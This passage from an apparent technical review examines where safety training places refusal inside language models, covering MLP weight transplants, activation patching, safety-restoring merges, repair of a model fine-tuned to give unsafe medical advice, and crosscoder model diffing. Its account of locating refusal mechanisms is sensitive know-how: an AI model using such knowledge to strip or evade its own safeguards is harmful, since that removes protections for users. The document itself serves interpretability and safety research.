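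Evidence from inside single models fits this. *How Alignment Routes* describes a small attention gate that detects sensitive content and triggers later heads, which strengthen the signal towards refusal. The gate supplies less than 1 per cent of the direct contribution to the output, but interventions showed that refusal depends on it. The same pattern appeared in twelve models from six developers. A component like this could easily look unimportant when transplanted into a base model, because the later heads there may not respond to it.

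The finding that MLPs matter more for producing refusal has good support from a larger sample. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 pretrained models with their instruction-trained versions. They converted the residual stream before and after each sublayer into scores z for possible next tokens, then calculated

refusal score = log Σ exp(z of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(z of compliance tokens)

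The change in this score across a sublayer shows how far that sublayer pushes the model towards refusing. Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones leaves the part of the push specific to harmful prompts. Summed over all layers, the MLPs' push grew with training in all 18 pairs, while attention's grew in 12. Training also raised the MLPs' positive push towards refusal words from 1.1 to 4.2 times their typical push towards matched sets of control words, so they weren't just writing more strongly in every direction.

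Weng and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using attention's output, even in the pretrained models, and that training did not systematically improve this. If training mainly changes what the model does with a signal that attention already carries, the base model's attention would be adequate for much of what refusal requires, which would help explain why the MLP transplant works as well as it does.

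### Are layers 8 to 11 special?

Zong and colleagues next copied the MLPs of four layers at a time. These are the refusals out of 30 for each block alone:

| MLPs copied | DeepSeek: TwinPrompt | DeepSeek: SGXSTest | DeepSeek: AdvBench | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layers 4–7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
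| Layers 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Layers 12–15 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layers 16–19 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layers 20–23 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layers 24–27 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layers 28–31 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They then ran a greedy search for each pair and collection, starting from the base model and repeatedly adding whichever block raised refusals most. One of their main findings is that all six searches selected layers 8 to 11 first. But the first step of a greedy search just picks the best single block, so this finding adds nothing to the table above, and the results in that table are much less impressive than "six out of six" sounds.

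On SGXSTest, every block scored zero in the Llama search, and five of the seven blocks tied at 3 in the DeepSeek search. Zong and colleagues broke ties by counting other acceptable answers, which gave no harmful information but did not explicitly refuse. That is a reasonable way to continue a search, but layers 8 to 11 did not stand out on refusals alone in either case. The published tables don't give the tie-breaking scores, so the margin is unknown.

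In each of the other four searches, layers 8 to 11 came out ahead by exactly one refusal: 7 against 6, 10 against 9, 2 against 1, and 1 against 0. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, which is standard for small samples, are almost the same for 7 of 30 (11.8 to 40.9 per cent) and 6 of 30 (9.5 to 37.3 per cent). Because both hybrids faced the same prompts, a sharper test would look only at the prompts on which they differed, but a net difference of one prompt could not be significant in any such test. A single borderline judgement by the people reading the answers could also have changed the winner.

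Combining the three collections tests the claim more fairly. In the DeepSeek pair, layers 8 to 11 produced 20 refusals on 90 prompts, compared with 15 for layers 16 to 19, 13 each for layers 4 to 7 and 12 to 15, and 9 for the weakest blocks. A chi-squared test of whether all seven blocks are equally effective gives a p-value of about 0.2, so these totals alone don't rule out equal effectiveness. The test is rough because it ignores the fact that the blocks were tested on the same prompts.

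The larger DeepSeek set gives somewhat better evidence. Layers 8 to 11 again produced the most refusals, with 13 of 100, followed by layers 20 to 23 with 11. The intervals still overlap heavily, at 7.8 to 21.0 and 6.3 to 18.6 per cent, but ranking first again on new prompts makes it more likely that layers 8 to 11 are one of the stronger blocks in this pair. In the Llama pair, single-block hybrids gave only four refusals in 720 answers. Three came from layers 8 to 11, but four refusals are too few to show much about which block matters most. Nearly all the refusal that the full MLP transplant carries over in that pair must depend on several blocks together.

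The larger transplants also don't fit well with the idea that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network. On the larger set, the first five, middle five and last five layers of the DeepSeek pair each produced 8 refusals. The second half of that network did better than the first half, 44 to 24, although layers 8 to 11 lie in the first half. In the Llama pair, the first half did far better on TwinPrompt and AdvBench. The two pairs therefore share a narrow win for one four-layer block, but their broader patterns across depth differ.

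Other research offers some support for a role for the middle layers, though not for these four in particular. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested safety training with LoRA, a method that adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. Correcting only 16 middle layers was often enough for a good balance between safety and reasoning, while correcting early or late layers worked less well. This shows where safety training can succeed when restricted to certain layers, but unrestricted training might make its changes elsewhere. The result is also imprecise about location, since 16 layers is half of a 32-layer network.

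*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports which layer works best for extracting a refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that researchers can add to make a model refuse. The best layer was 11 in Llama-3.1-8B, which matches Zong and colleagues' block, but 23 in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. The Llama result is weaker support than it looks because layer 11 was also best in the pretrained version. That layer may be a good place to extract the direction whether or not training changed the weights there.

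Weng and colleagues' measurements point to much later layers. In the median model, the last quarter of the network supplied 23 per cent of the MLPs' positive push towards refusal before training and 64 per cent after it. This needn't contradict the transplants, because the measurements show where the push appears in the residual stream, while a transplant tests which changed weights can cause refusals. If training changes weights in layer 9 so that they produce a stronger warning signal, an MLP in layer 25 may push harder towards refusal even if its own weights have barely changed.

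### What else the transplants may have moved

It is still unclear whether the base in the Llama pair was Meta's pretrained model or its instruct variant. Zong and colleagues report that the safety-trained model came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the hosting company Featherless gives the same origin in its listing, *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft* (2025), but this does not establish which checkpoint Zong and colleagues used as the base.

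The filter weakly suggests that the base model was pretrained only, rather than Meta's instruct model. Zong and colleagues needed 30 AdvBench requests that the base model would answer. These should be easy to find with a pretrained model and harder with the instruct model, which already refuses many harmful requests. Finding 30 with the instruct model might still be possible, since AdvBench has 520 requests and, in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 10.2 per cent of the English prompts in another collection.

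If the base was the pretrained model, the transplants moved instruction-following as well as refusal. A pretrained model may respond to a request by continuing it as if it were part of a document. Four layers of instruction-trained MLPs might be too few to turn such a model into an assistant, which would explain why single blocks did almost nothing. The need to transfer instruction-following might also explain why the first half of the network mattered so much. Sun and colleagues swapped weights to trace instruction-following and found its likely sources in shallow neurons. Repeating the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base would show whether this explanation is right.

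A different complication in the DeepSeek pair is that the base model may already have been able to refuse. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that pruning neurons involved in reasoning restored safe behaviour in R1, the family that includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Since pruning adds no new weights, the ability to refuse must have been present already, and the paper concludes that unsafe requests were failing to activate it. RealSafe-R1-7B's MLPs may then have triggered dormant refusal in the base model rather than supplying the whole mechanism. A small trigger could come from many places, which would fit the fairly even single-block results in this pair. The transplants are still evidence about which trained weights can restore refusal, but they would be weaker evidence about where a model without any earlier safety training would have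 to change.

### Swapping in the other direction

Zong and colleagues did not run reverse transplants, so they could not test whether RealSafe-R1-7B needs layers 8 to 11 to refuse. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) shows how such an experiment could work for a different behaviour. Models often give less varied answers after instruction training, so Zhang and colleagues put blocks of consecutive pretrained layers back into trained models to recover the variety.

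To choose which layers to swap, they tested every run of consecutive layers on simple requests, such as picking a random number from 0 to 5. They measured the hybrid's probability on permitted answers, which would fall if the swap damaged the model, and the entropy over those answers, which rises as the choice becomes more even. For Llama-3.1-8B, swapping layers 12 to 17 gave the highest entropy while keeping at least 90 per cent of the trained model's probability on permitted answers. On open-ended questions, the chosen swaps more than doubled the entropy of correct answers on average across three models, while precision fell by only 1.8 per cent.

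They also swapped the same number of layers at the start or end of the network. Swapping early layers made little difference, and swapping late layers sometimes lowered the quality of the answers. The late control for Qwen2.5-7B is puzzling. They restored layers 12 to 27, which are already the last 16 of the model's 28 layers, so the control should have been the same hybrid, yet they report a large drop in precision. The general design would still suit refusal well, because controls of equal size separate the effect of a block's position from the effect of replacing that many weights.

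*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) also swaps in both directions, but it swaps the keys and values that attention has stored for earlier tokens instead of weights. According to the paper, a swap between identical models would change nothing. Copying a model's blocks into itself would be an equally easy way to check the code for a weight swap.

### Merging models to keep them safe

Engineers also merge safety-trained layers with other layers for practical reasons. A merge can work well without showing that safety sits in particular layers, though such results are sometimes cited as evidence that it does.

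Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the new data is harmless. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems, and its rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a collection of harmful prompts, rose from 5.0 to 27.8 per cent. To repair it, they trained a second version of the chat model on safety examples and merged its changes into the mathematics model, but only where the mathematics training looked unsafe. For each weight matrix they calculated

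V = W(chat) − W(pretrained)

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cosine similarity of ΔW and CΔW

Here ΔW is the change that mathematics training made to a weight matrix. A low ρ means ΔW points away from the directions in which the developer's chat training moved that matrix. Where ρ was below a chosen threshold, the researchers replaced ΔW with a weighted average of the mathematics and safety changes.

The repair reduced harmful answers to 7.5 per cent, while accuracy on the mathematics problems fell only from 27.4 to 27.0 per cent. For Qwen-2-7B-Instruct trained on the same mathematics data, it reduced harmful answers from 25.3 to 8.2 per cent. That model's rate had been 18.2 per cent before the mathematics training, so the merge added the effects of new safety training as well as restoring what the model had lost.

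This makes it hard to tell from the result where safety training acts. V contains everything that separates the chat model from the pretrained one, including its ability to follow instructions. Djuhera and colleagues also tuned the threshold and the averaging weights to get a good balance. Raising the threshold so that more matrices were merged steadily improved safety, as one would expect if the safety model's changes helped in many places. A test of location would compare the selected matrices with the same number chosen at random. It would also apply the safety model's changes without averaging, so that the size of the change did not vary with its location.

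*SLDR* (2026) also repairs models through a few selected layers, and reports that strengthening some layers increases refusal while strengthening others decreases it. A merge could therefore improve safety by removing something that suppresses refusal, without changing the weights that produce refusal.

In *Layer-wise Swapping*, Shin and Hwang tried to transfer English safety training to Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they trained a language expert for each language on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions, and a safety expert on 2,000 English safety examples. They measured how far each layer had moved in each expert, relative to the layer's original size, and converted this to a share of that expert's total movement. The merged model took each layer from the expert where its share was larger, except that the two versions were averaged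 if the shares differed by no more than 0.001. A second method made the same choice separately for attention and MLPs.

The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers across the four languages on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3Guard, judged the answers, and their figures appear in that order.

| Model | Llama | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
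| Before either training | 46.0 / 32.6 | 41.4 / 22.2 |
| Language expert | 53.9 / 37.8 | 51.9 / 32.3 |
| Safety expert | 24.2 / 16.0 | 41.3 / 21.6 |
| Fixed layer swap | 31.5 / 21.2 | 40.0 / 21.5 |
| Layers chosen by movement | 31.4 / 18.7 | 38.1 / 21.5 |
| Attention and MLPs chosen by movement | 31.4 / 19.3 | 39.4 / 21.8 |

On average, the merges were clearly safer than the language experts and kept similar scores on general tests, but individual results varied widely. With layers chosen by movement, Gemma's figure for Llama in Korean fell from 57.9 to 12.8 per cent, while Qwen3's figure for Swahili rose from 73.4 to 74.3. The Swahili results deserve little weight because the two judges agreed with human labels on only 64 and 70 per cent of a sample of 50 answers.

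Choosing layers by movement did little better than the fixed swap, which for Llama took the middle 20 layers from the safety expert and the other 12 from the language expert. Those 20 layers closed about 75 per cent of the gap between the two experts, according to either judge. If safety were spread evenly across all 32 layers and its effects added up, 20 layers would close 62.5 per cent. So a merge can produce a large practical improvement even if safety is only slightly concentrated in the layers it uses, or perhaps not concentrated there at all.

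One of Shin and Hwang's follow-up experiments comes closer to a controlled comparison. For Llama in Bengali, they varied how many layers at the bottom and top came from the language expert. Increasing the number at the bottom from 6 to 10 raised the unsafe rate, as judged by Qwen3Guard, from 19.3 to 28.3 per cent, while increasing the number at the top from 2 to 6 raised it only from 23.7 to 24.1 per cent. Each figure is an average over the settings for the other end. Both changes replaced four layers, so the number of layers replaced can't explain the difference. Layers 6 to 9 seem to have mattered much more than layers 26 to 29, which agrees loosely with Zong and colleagues. But the language expert's training had itself made the model less safe, so the increase could reflect either the loss of safety training from layers 6 to 9 or harm that the language training had done there. Only a swap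 with the original Llama layers could distinguish the two.

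## Source and route: patching activations between the two models

A weight transplant shows whether a part's trained weights are enough to cause refusal. Researchers can also copy a part's activations, the numbers it computes while the model reads a prompt. Training can change a part's activations without changing its weights, because its input includes what earlier parts have added to the residual stream. Suppose safety training alters an MLP in layer 5 so that it adds a warning signal for harmful requests, and an unchanged attention head in layer 15 carries that signal to the position where the answer begins. The MLP is the source of the new refusals, and the head is only a route. Copying the head's weights into the base model would do nothing, since they are the same in both models, but copying its output might be enough to make the base model refuse.

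### How activation patching works

In its original form, activation patching uses one model and two prompts, such as a harmful request and a harmless one with similar wording:

1. Run the model on the harmful request and save every part's activations.
2. Run it on the harmless request and record a score, such as how much more probable a refusal is than a compliant answer.
3. Run it on the harmless request again, but overwrite one part's activation with the saved one and let the later layers carry on from there.
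4. Compare the scores from steps 2 and 3.

If the score rises, that part's output carries something that pushes the model towards refusing.

Cross-model patching keeps the prompt the same and changes the model. The researcher runs the safety-trained model on a harmful request and saves its activations, then runs the base model on the same request, replacing one of its activations with the corresponding saved one. Differences in wording therefore can't explain the result, but the two models must use roughly the same internal coordinates, as with a weight swap.

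Sun and colleagues put both kinds of copying on one scale. For a component c and a score F, they calculate

E_w(c) = average of [F(base with c's trained weights) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

E_a(c) = average of [F(base with c's saved activation) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

E_w is a sufficiency score for a transplanted block, and E_a is the same score for a patched activation. They can differ widely because a saved activation includes the effects of all the fine-tuned layers before it, while a transplanted block receives its input from the base model's layers.

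A toy model with two parts shows how. The first part outputs a number, the second part multiplies it by a multiplier, and F is the product. In the first version, training raises the first part's output from 0 to 1, and the multiplier stays at 5. In the second version, training also raises the multiplier from 0 to 5.

| Part | Version 1: E_w | Version 1: E_a | Version 2: E_w | Version 2: E_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
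| First part | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The multiplier has the same pair of scores in both versions, although training changed its weights only in the second. A high E_a with a low E_w therefore doesn't prove that a part is an unchanged route. Its weights may have changed in a way that has no effect until an earlier part changes too. A reverse transplant, which puts the base multiplier into the trained model, would distinguish the two cases. It changes nothing in the first version and reduces F from 5 to 0 in the second.

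### Weight Patching: sources, routes and execution

Sun and colleagues applied both tests to instruction following, using pretrained and instruction-trained versions of three Llama models. They chose instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters, using no commas, or putting a title in double angle brackets.

They needed a score for a whole answer, because the next token alone is little evidence of whether a model will keep avoiding commas, so they looked for a signal inside the model. To get a direction for each layer, they ran the trained model on prompts with and without an instruction and averaged the difference between the residual streams at one position. They then added each direction to the pretrained model and chose the layer where this best restored instruction following. That was layer 17 of 28 in the 3-billion-weight model, layer 20 of 32 in the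 8-billion one and layer 27 of 40 in the 13-billion one. They call the chosen direction the anchor, and F is the similarity between a model's state at that layer and the anchor.

Because of this choice, a high E_w shows only that a component's weights help to recreate the signal, not necessarily the behaviour. Components after the anchor layer can't affect F, so the researchers scored them by how close an intervention brought the pretrained model's next-token probabilities to the trained model's.

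Testing single neurons by exact transplant is slow. The 3-billion-weight model has about 229,000 of them, and working through them took around 25 hours on three graphics cards. For the 13-billion-weight model it took around 20 days. Sun and colleagues therefore used a first-order approximation:

E_w(c) ≈ average of [Σ Δθ_p × ∂F/∂θ_p] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

This is the earlier sum of each weight's movement times its sensitivity, taken over the weights p in component c, with the sensitivities measured in the base model. One backward pass gives all the sensitivities, which reduced the time to 6 seconds for the smallest model and 28 seconds for the largest.

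The approximation is only moderately faithful. About two thirds of the 20 top-ranked heads were the same under both methods. For the 1,000 top-ranked neurons, the overlap was 80 per cent in the smallest model but 53 and 49 per cent in the two larger models. This matters because the main experiments use the approximation to rank neurons.

Activation patching mostly gave high scores to attention heads in the middle layers and neurons close to them, while the weight scores were highest for MLP neurons in shallow layers. We would expect this difference if many sources feed a few routes. For example, suppose 100 neurons each supply a hundredth of a signal and one head collects it. Each neuron scores 0.01 on both tests, while the head can score 1 for its activation and 0 for its weights.

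Removing and restoring the parts supported this division. When Sun and colleagues removed a small number of the middle-layer heads, the trained model became much worse at following the instruction, but restoring those heads in the pretrained model recovered little of this ability. The shallow neurons were important in both tests, as were neurons after the anchor layer, many of which promoted words or symbols connected with the instruction. They conclude that shallow neurons create the signal, middle heads gather and route it, and later neurons turn it into text. They found a similar contrast between heads and neurons in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, but did not separate early parts from late ones in those models.

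They also traced which neurons supplied the 20 highest-ranked heads. On average across the heads and six tasks, the weight scores had already identified between 34 and 37 per cent of the traced neurons. That is far above chance, but some agreement is expected because both calculations multiply the same weight changes by gradients of the same anchor score. Copying the top 5 per cent of components also worked better when they ranked them by weight score than by activation score, but the weight score favours the kind of copying that this experiment used.

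A merging experiment gives more independent support. Sun and colleagues combined a coding model with an instruction-following one and used the weight scores to set each model's share in every head and neuron. The merged model scored 54.0 on a test of instruction following, compared with 40.3 for plain averaging. It also outscored the instruction-following model, which got 35.5, so the method must have done more than preserve that model's skill.

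These results come from six formatting instructions, which the researchers chose because the other instructions in the collection gave directions too weak to use. Refusal might have the same three stages, though this is conjecture. It fits Zong and colleagues' experiments, in which transplanting MLPs worked better than transplanting attention. It also fits Weng and colleagues' evidence that attention carries information about harm even before training, while late MLPs push towards refusal after it. If so, safety training would create a signal in fairly early MLPs, existing attention heads would pass it on, and late MLPs would produce the refusal.

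Two further details would matter if the conjecture is right. First, the shallow neurons behaved like a threshold. Removing a small set made performance collapse, even though no single neuron accounted for much of it, so single-neuron scores would poorly capture how the neurons work together. Second, the neurons differed between instructions. Restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one task usually helped that task most. Refusals of weapons requests and of requests for hateful text might likewise start from different neurons, and a search on one kind of request would then miss sources that matter for the other.

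### Fine-tuning can strengthen a circuit that already exists

Cross-model patching was first used to study capability. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked why training on arithmetic made Llama-7B better at keeping track of objects. Each prompt described the contents of seven boxes, and the model had to say what was in one of them. Llama-7B was right 66 per cent of the time, and two versions trained on arithmetic were right 82 per cent of the time.

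The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that did the task. To test it, they replaced each remaining head's output with its average and left the MLPs alone. The circuit alone matched the full model's score of 66 per cent. The same heads scored 73 and 72 per cent in the two arithmetic models, while random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero. So most of the old circuit was still in use after training, but it no longer accounted for all of the models' performance. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models separately, they found larger circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original one.

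Prakash and colleagues then copied activations from each arithmetic model into Llama-7B, one group of heads at a time. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B's performance to the arithmetic models' level. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped a lot.

They conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. But the fetching heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs include every improvement made before them. These heads may only pass the gain along, with their own weights hardly changed. The experiment shows where the whole gain passes through, but measuring how much of it these heads create would require transplanting their weights. One of the two arithmetic models was fully fine-tuned and the other was fine-tuned with LoRA, so cross-model patching isn't limited to models that share frozen original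 weights.

A later experiment shows that a representation can become clearer during training without accounting for much of the improvement. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions such as which month comes four months after June. Accuracy rose from 36.3 to 71.9 per cent. The model represents the numbers involved as positions on circles, and training made those circles cleaner. Copying only the cleaner circles into the original model raised accuracy to just 37.3 per cent, but copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the gain.

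They found the same in a second task, breaking lines of text at a fixed width. Training reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, but copying the improved representation of line length reduced it only to 12.9. So if a model separates harmful from harmless prompts more clearly after safety training, that alone would not show that the clearer separation causes the extra refusals.

### Chaudhury's layer 8

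One study uses cross-model patching to argue that alignment training acts in a very narrow place. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-trained version on 80 prompts from Anthropic's collection of human preferences. Each prompt came with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the score was the difference between their log-probabilities:

Δ log p = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

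Chaudhury replaced the hidden state at one layer of the base model with the trained model's and measured the change in this score. Most of the reported effect was at layer 8 of 16 (counting from 0), in the middle of the network.

Replacing a layer's whole state can't isolate that layer's effect. The state after layer 8 is the running total of everything the model has computed so far, and the later layers have no other source of information. If the patch covers every position in the text, the result is the same as for a hybrid with layers 0 to 8 from the trained model and layers 9 to 15 from the base model, so any effect comes from the first nine layers together. Estimating what layer 8 adds requires subtracting the effect of the same patch at layer 7.

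The reported lack of an effect in late layers is also puzzling. After the last layer, the model only has to convert the state into probabilities, so a full patch there should reproduce almost the whole difference between the base and trained models. If it had little effect, either the patch replaced only part of the state, or the two models barely differed on this score. In the second case, a peak in the middle layers would mean that the hybrid favoured the preferred answers more than the trained model did, so the patch would not simply have transferred what training had added.

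The second piece of evidence for layer 8 is a regression. For each prompt, Chaudhury measured how far apart the two models' states were at every layer, then used LASSO to predict the effect of patching from these distances. LASSO sets the coefficients of less useful predictors to zero, and only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient (−0.18).

The minus sign means that prompts on which the models differed more at layer 8 had *smaller* gains from patching, which is odd if that difference produces the gain. The coefficient also looks tiny. Chaudhury standardized the distances but not the gains, so a typical difference in distance would go with a change of 0.18 in the score, while the average gain reported for a patch at layer 9 was about 160. With 80 prompts and 16 predictors that probably rise and fall together, LASSO may keep one layer and drop its neighbours almost by chance. Repeating the regression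 on resampled prompts would show whether LASSO keeps choosing layer 8.

Some of the supporting tests have other explanations. The score rose when Chaudhury used states saved while the trained model processed preferred answers, and fell with states from rejected answers. But those states also hold information about the answers' wording, which could make an answer more probable whether or not people preferred it. Chaudhury also reports that four directions were enough to reproduce nearly the full effect, which would make the change very simple as well as local. Their share of the variance is about 15 per cent in the text, but the accompanying table, which is for layer 9, gives a ratio of 0.986.

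Patching in the opposite direction, from the base model into the trained one, made little difference. Chaudhury takes this as a sign that alignment information flows one way. It is also evidence against a bottleneck at layer 8, since a trained model that depended on its activations there should have done worse with the base model's. The pattern is closer to an OR gate, in which trained layers either before or after the patch are enough to produce the trained behavior.

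It is also unclear what kind of training the experiment tested. Chaudhury describes the trained model as supervised fine-tuned in the text, labels it as a product of direct preference optimization in a figure, and draws conclusions about human preferences in general. The prompts mix helpfulness with harmlessness. Chaudhury acknowledges that one model pair and a small sample limit the findings. Even a clean result would have reflected all the effects of instruction training on a small model, including refusal.

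### Repairing a model with 17 attention heads

An exploratory experiment from 2026 used cross-model patching to repair versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had been trained with LoRA to give bad medical advice. Because this later training had caused the harm, the researcher patched from the base model into the fine-tuned one, aiming to copy as little as possible.

The search in Qwen covered 1,008 units: 784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices. The researcher started with the 200 units that the training had changed most. They patched in each unit's activations from the good model and kept the units that clearly improved answers to multiple-choice medical questions without harming answers to science questions. They then added units one at a time, keeping each one only if it improved the whole set. The final set contained 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices.

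A language model that did not know which method had produced which answer then graded written replies to 36 new medical questions:

| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Outputs of 17 heads pasted in | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
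| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| One crosscoder feature (from a tool that compares two models' features) | 1 | 4 | 31 |

Pasting in the heads' outputs worked nearly as well as using the good model. The examples in the prompt produced nearly as many safe answers but left nine unsafe ones, compared with one for the heads. In Llama, a similar search found 14 units, which raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the good Llama model. This result took some tuning because the settings from Qwen at first produced almost no repair.

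These heads may be purely routes. According to the researcher, the harmful training changed only the down matrices of the MLPs. If so, the heads' weights are identical in the good and bad models, and transplanting them would have no effect, even though pasting in their outputs nearly cured the bad model. The account of the search casts some doubt on this, because heads with unchanged weights should have ranked last by weight change, and it is unclear how they reached the final 200. Either way, the units that training changed most were not the ones that mattered most when pasted in, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.17.

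The repair also requires running the good model alongside the bad one on the same text. The 17 heads continually deliver results from the good model's earlier layers, so the experiment shows that these heads can carry enough information for safe answers, but it reveals little about where the bad advice came from. The information the heads carry may not be specific to medicine, because pasting them in also strengthened the model's preference for correct answers to the science questions, by 4.3 points on the scale the researcher used, compared with 0.2 for 17 random units.

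The researcher says patching works only one way, curing the bad model but not corrupting the good one. The evidence that it can't corrupt the good model comes from a single direction, the average difference between the two models' states. Removing this direction from the bad model raised safe answers from 1 to 6 of 15. Adding it to the good model lowered them from 14 to 9, but adding a random direction of the same size lowered them to 12. The researcher did not run the direct test, which would have been to paste the bad model's heads into the good one.

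In that experiment, adding the direction to the good model produced only two unsafe written answers out of 15, against one for the random direction. On multiple-choice questions, however, it removed the model's preference for safe answers, reducing it from +25.1 to −0.2, while the random direction left it at +19.9. The multiple-choice score alone would have suggested that the direction had completely installed the bad behaviour. A patching study that scores refusal by the probability of a few opening words could go wrong in the same way.

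### Comparing depths

The models have between 16 and 40 layers, so layer numbers are only comparable as fractions of depth. In the table, each range runs from the start of the first layer named to the end of the last, counting from layer 0.

| Behaviour and model | What the location refers to | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | Best single MLP transplant | 8–11 of 32 | 25–38% |
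| Refusal, DeepSeek 7B | Best single MLP transplant | 8–11 of 28 | 29–43% |
| Preferred answers, Llama-3.2-1B | Largest whole-state effect | 8 of 16 | 50–56% |
| Medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B | The 17 pasted heads | 12–19 of 28 | 43–71% |
| Formatting instructions, three Llama models | Anchor direction | 17 of 28, 20 of 32, 27 of 40 | about 60–70% |

Layer 8 is halfway up Chaudhury's model but only a quarter of the way up Llama-3.1-8B, so the two findings don't confirm each other. The weight transplants point to earlier layers than the activation methods do, as expected if sources come before routes. But activation methods would tend to point to later layers anyway, because later activations include more of what training changed. The behaviours also differ from row to row, and the two refusal rows rest on margins of a single answer on several of the prompt collections. Every row falls in the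 middle half of the network, but this means little because a layer picked at random would land there half the time. A firmer comparison would measure E_w and E_a for refusal in the same pair of models, with the same prompts and block sizes. It would also need reverse transplants, because later parts of the network can partly compensate for a change (self-repair) and so hide the importance of a source.

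## Model diffing: changes located in features instead of blocks

Unlike refusal counts, model diffing might show whether a transplant has carried over an ability to recognise harm, a general reluctance to answer, or both. It compares what the two models represent, usually by running both on the same text and looking for features that training changed. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for something recognisable, such as a request for dangerous instructions.

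### One dictionary for two models

A model seems to represent many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so they overlap and are hard to read off directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a feature's decoder vector, which gives the feature's direction. Each f is the feature's activation, or how strongly it is present at one position in the text, and b is a constant. Almost all the f values are zero at any one position. A question in French about poison might be split into separate vectors for French, questions and poison.

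Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this to two models. Their crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text and calculates one f for each feature, but gives the feature two decoder vectors, one per model:

ĥ(base) = Σ f_j d_j(base) + b(base)

ĥ(trained) = Σ f_j d_j(trained) + b(trained)

Training adjusts the crosscoder to make this loss as small as possible:

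‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(trained) − ĥ(trained)‖² + λ Σ f_j [‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(trained)‖]

The first two terms measure reconstruction error. The last is an L1 sparsity penalty, which pushes the crosscoder to use few features, and λ sets its strength.

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the trained model, its base decoder should shrink to nothing. The lengths of the two decoders therefore give a score:

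r = ½ [1 + (‖d(trained)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / the larger of the two lengths]

The value is 0.5 when the base and chat decoders have equal lengths, and 1 when the base decoder has zero length. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) classify a feature as base-only if its value is from 0 to 0.1, shared if it is from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only (apparently new) if it is from 0.9 to 1.

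Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model, and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model-specific group had between four and five thousand features, most with no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared features had decoder vectors that pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the vectors were barely aligned or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways, which a search for new features alone would miss.

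### How the penalty can make a shared feature look new

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 0.4 to the base model's activations and a vector of length 1, in the same direction, to the trained model's. The concept is weaker in the base model but clearly present. The table gives each model's part of the loss (squared error plus penalty) for several decoder lengths, with f and λ set to 1.

| Decoder length | Base model | Trained model |
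|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 + 0 = 0.16 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.36 + 0.4 = 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.36 + 1 = 1.36 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The loss is lowest when the base decoder has length 0 and the trained decoder has length 0.5. The score r is then 1, so the feature looks entirely new, although the true lengths would give 0.8. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

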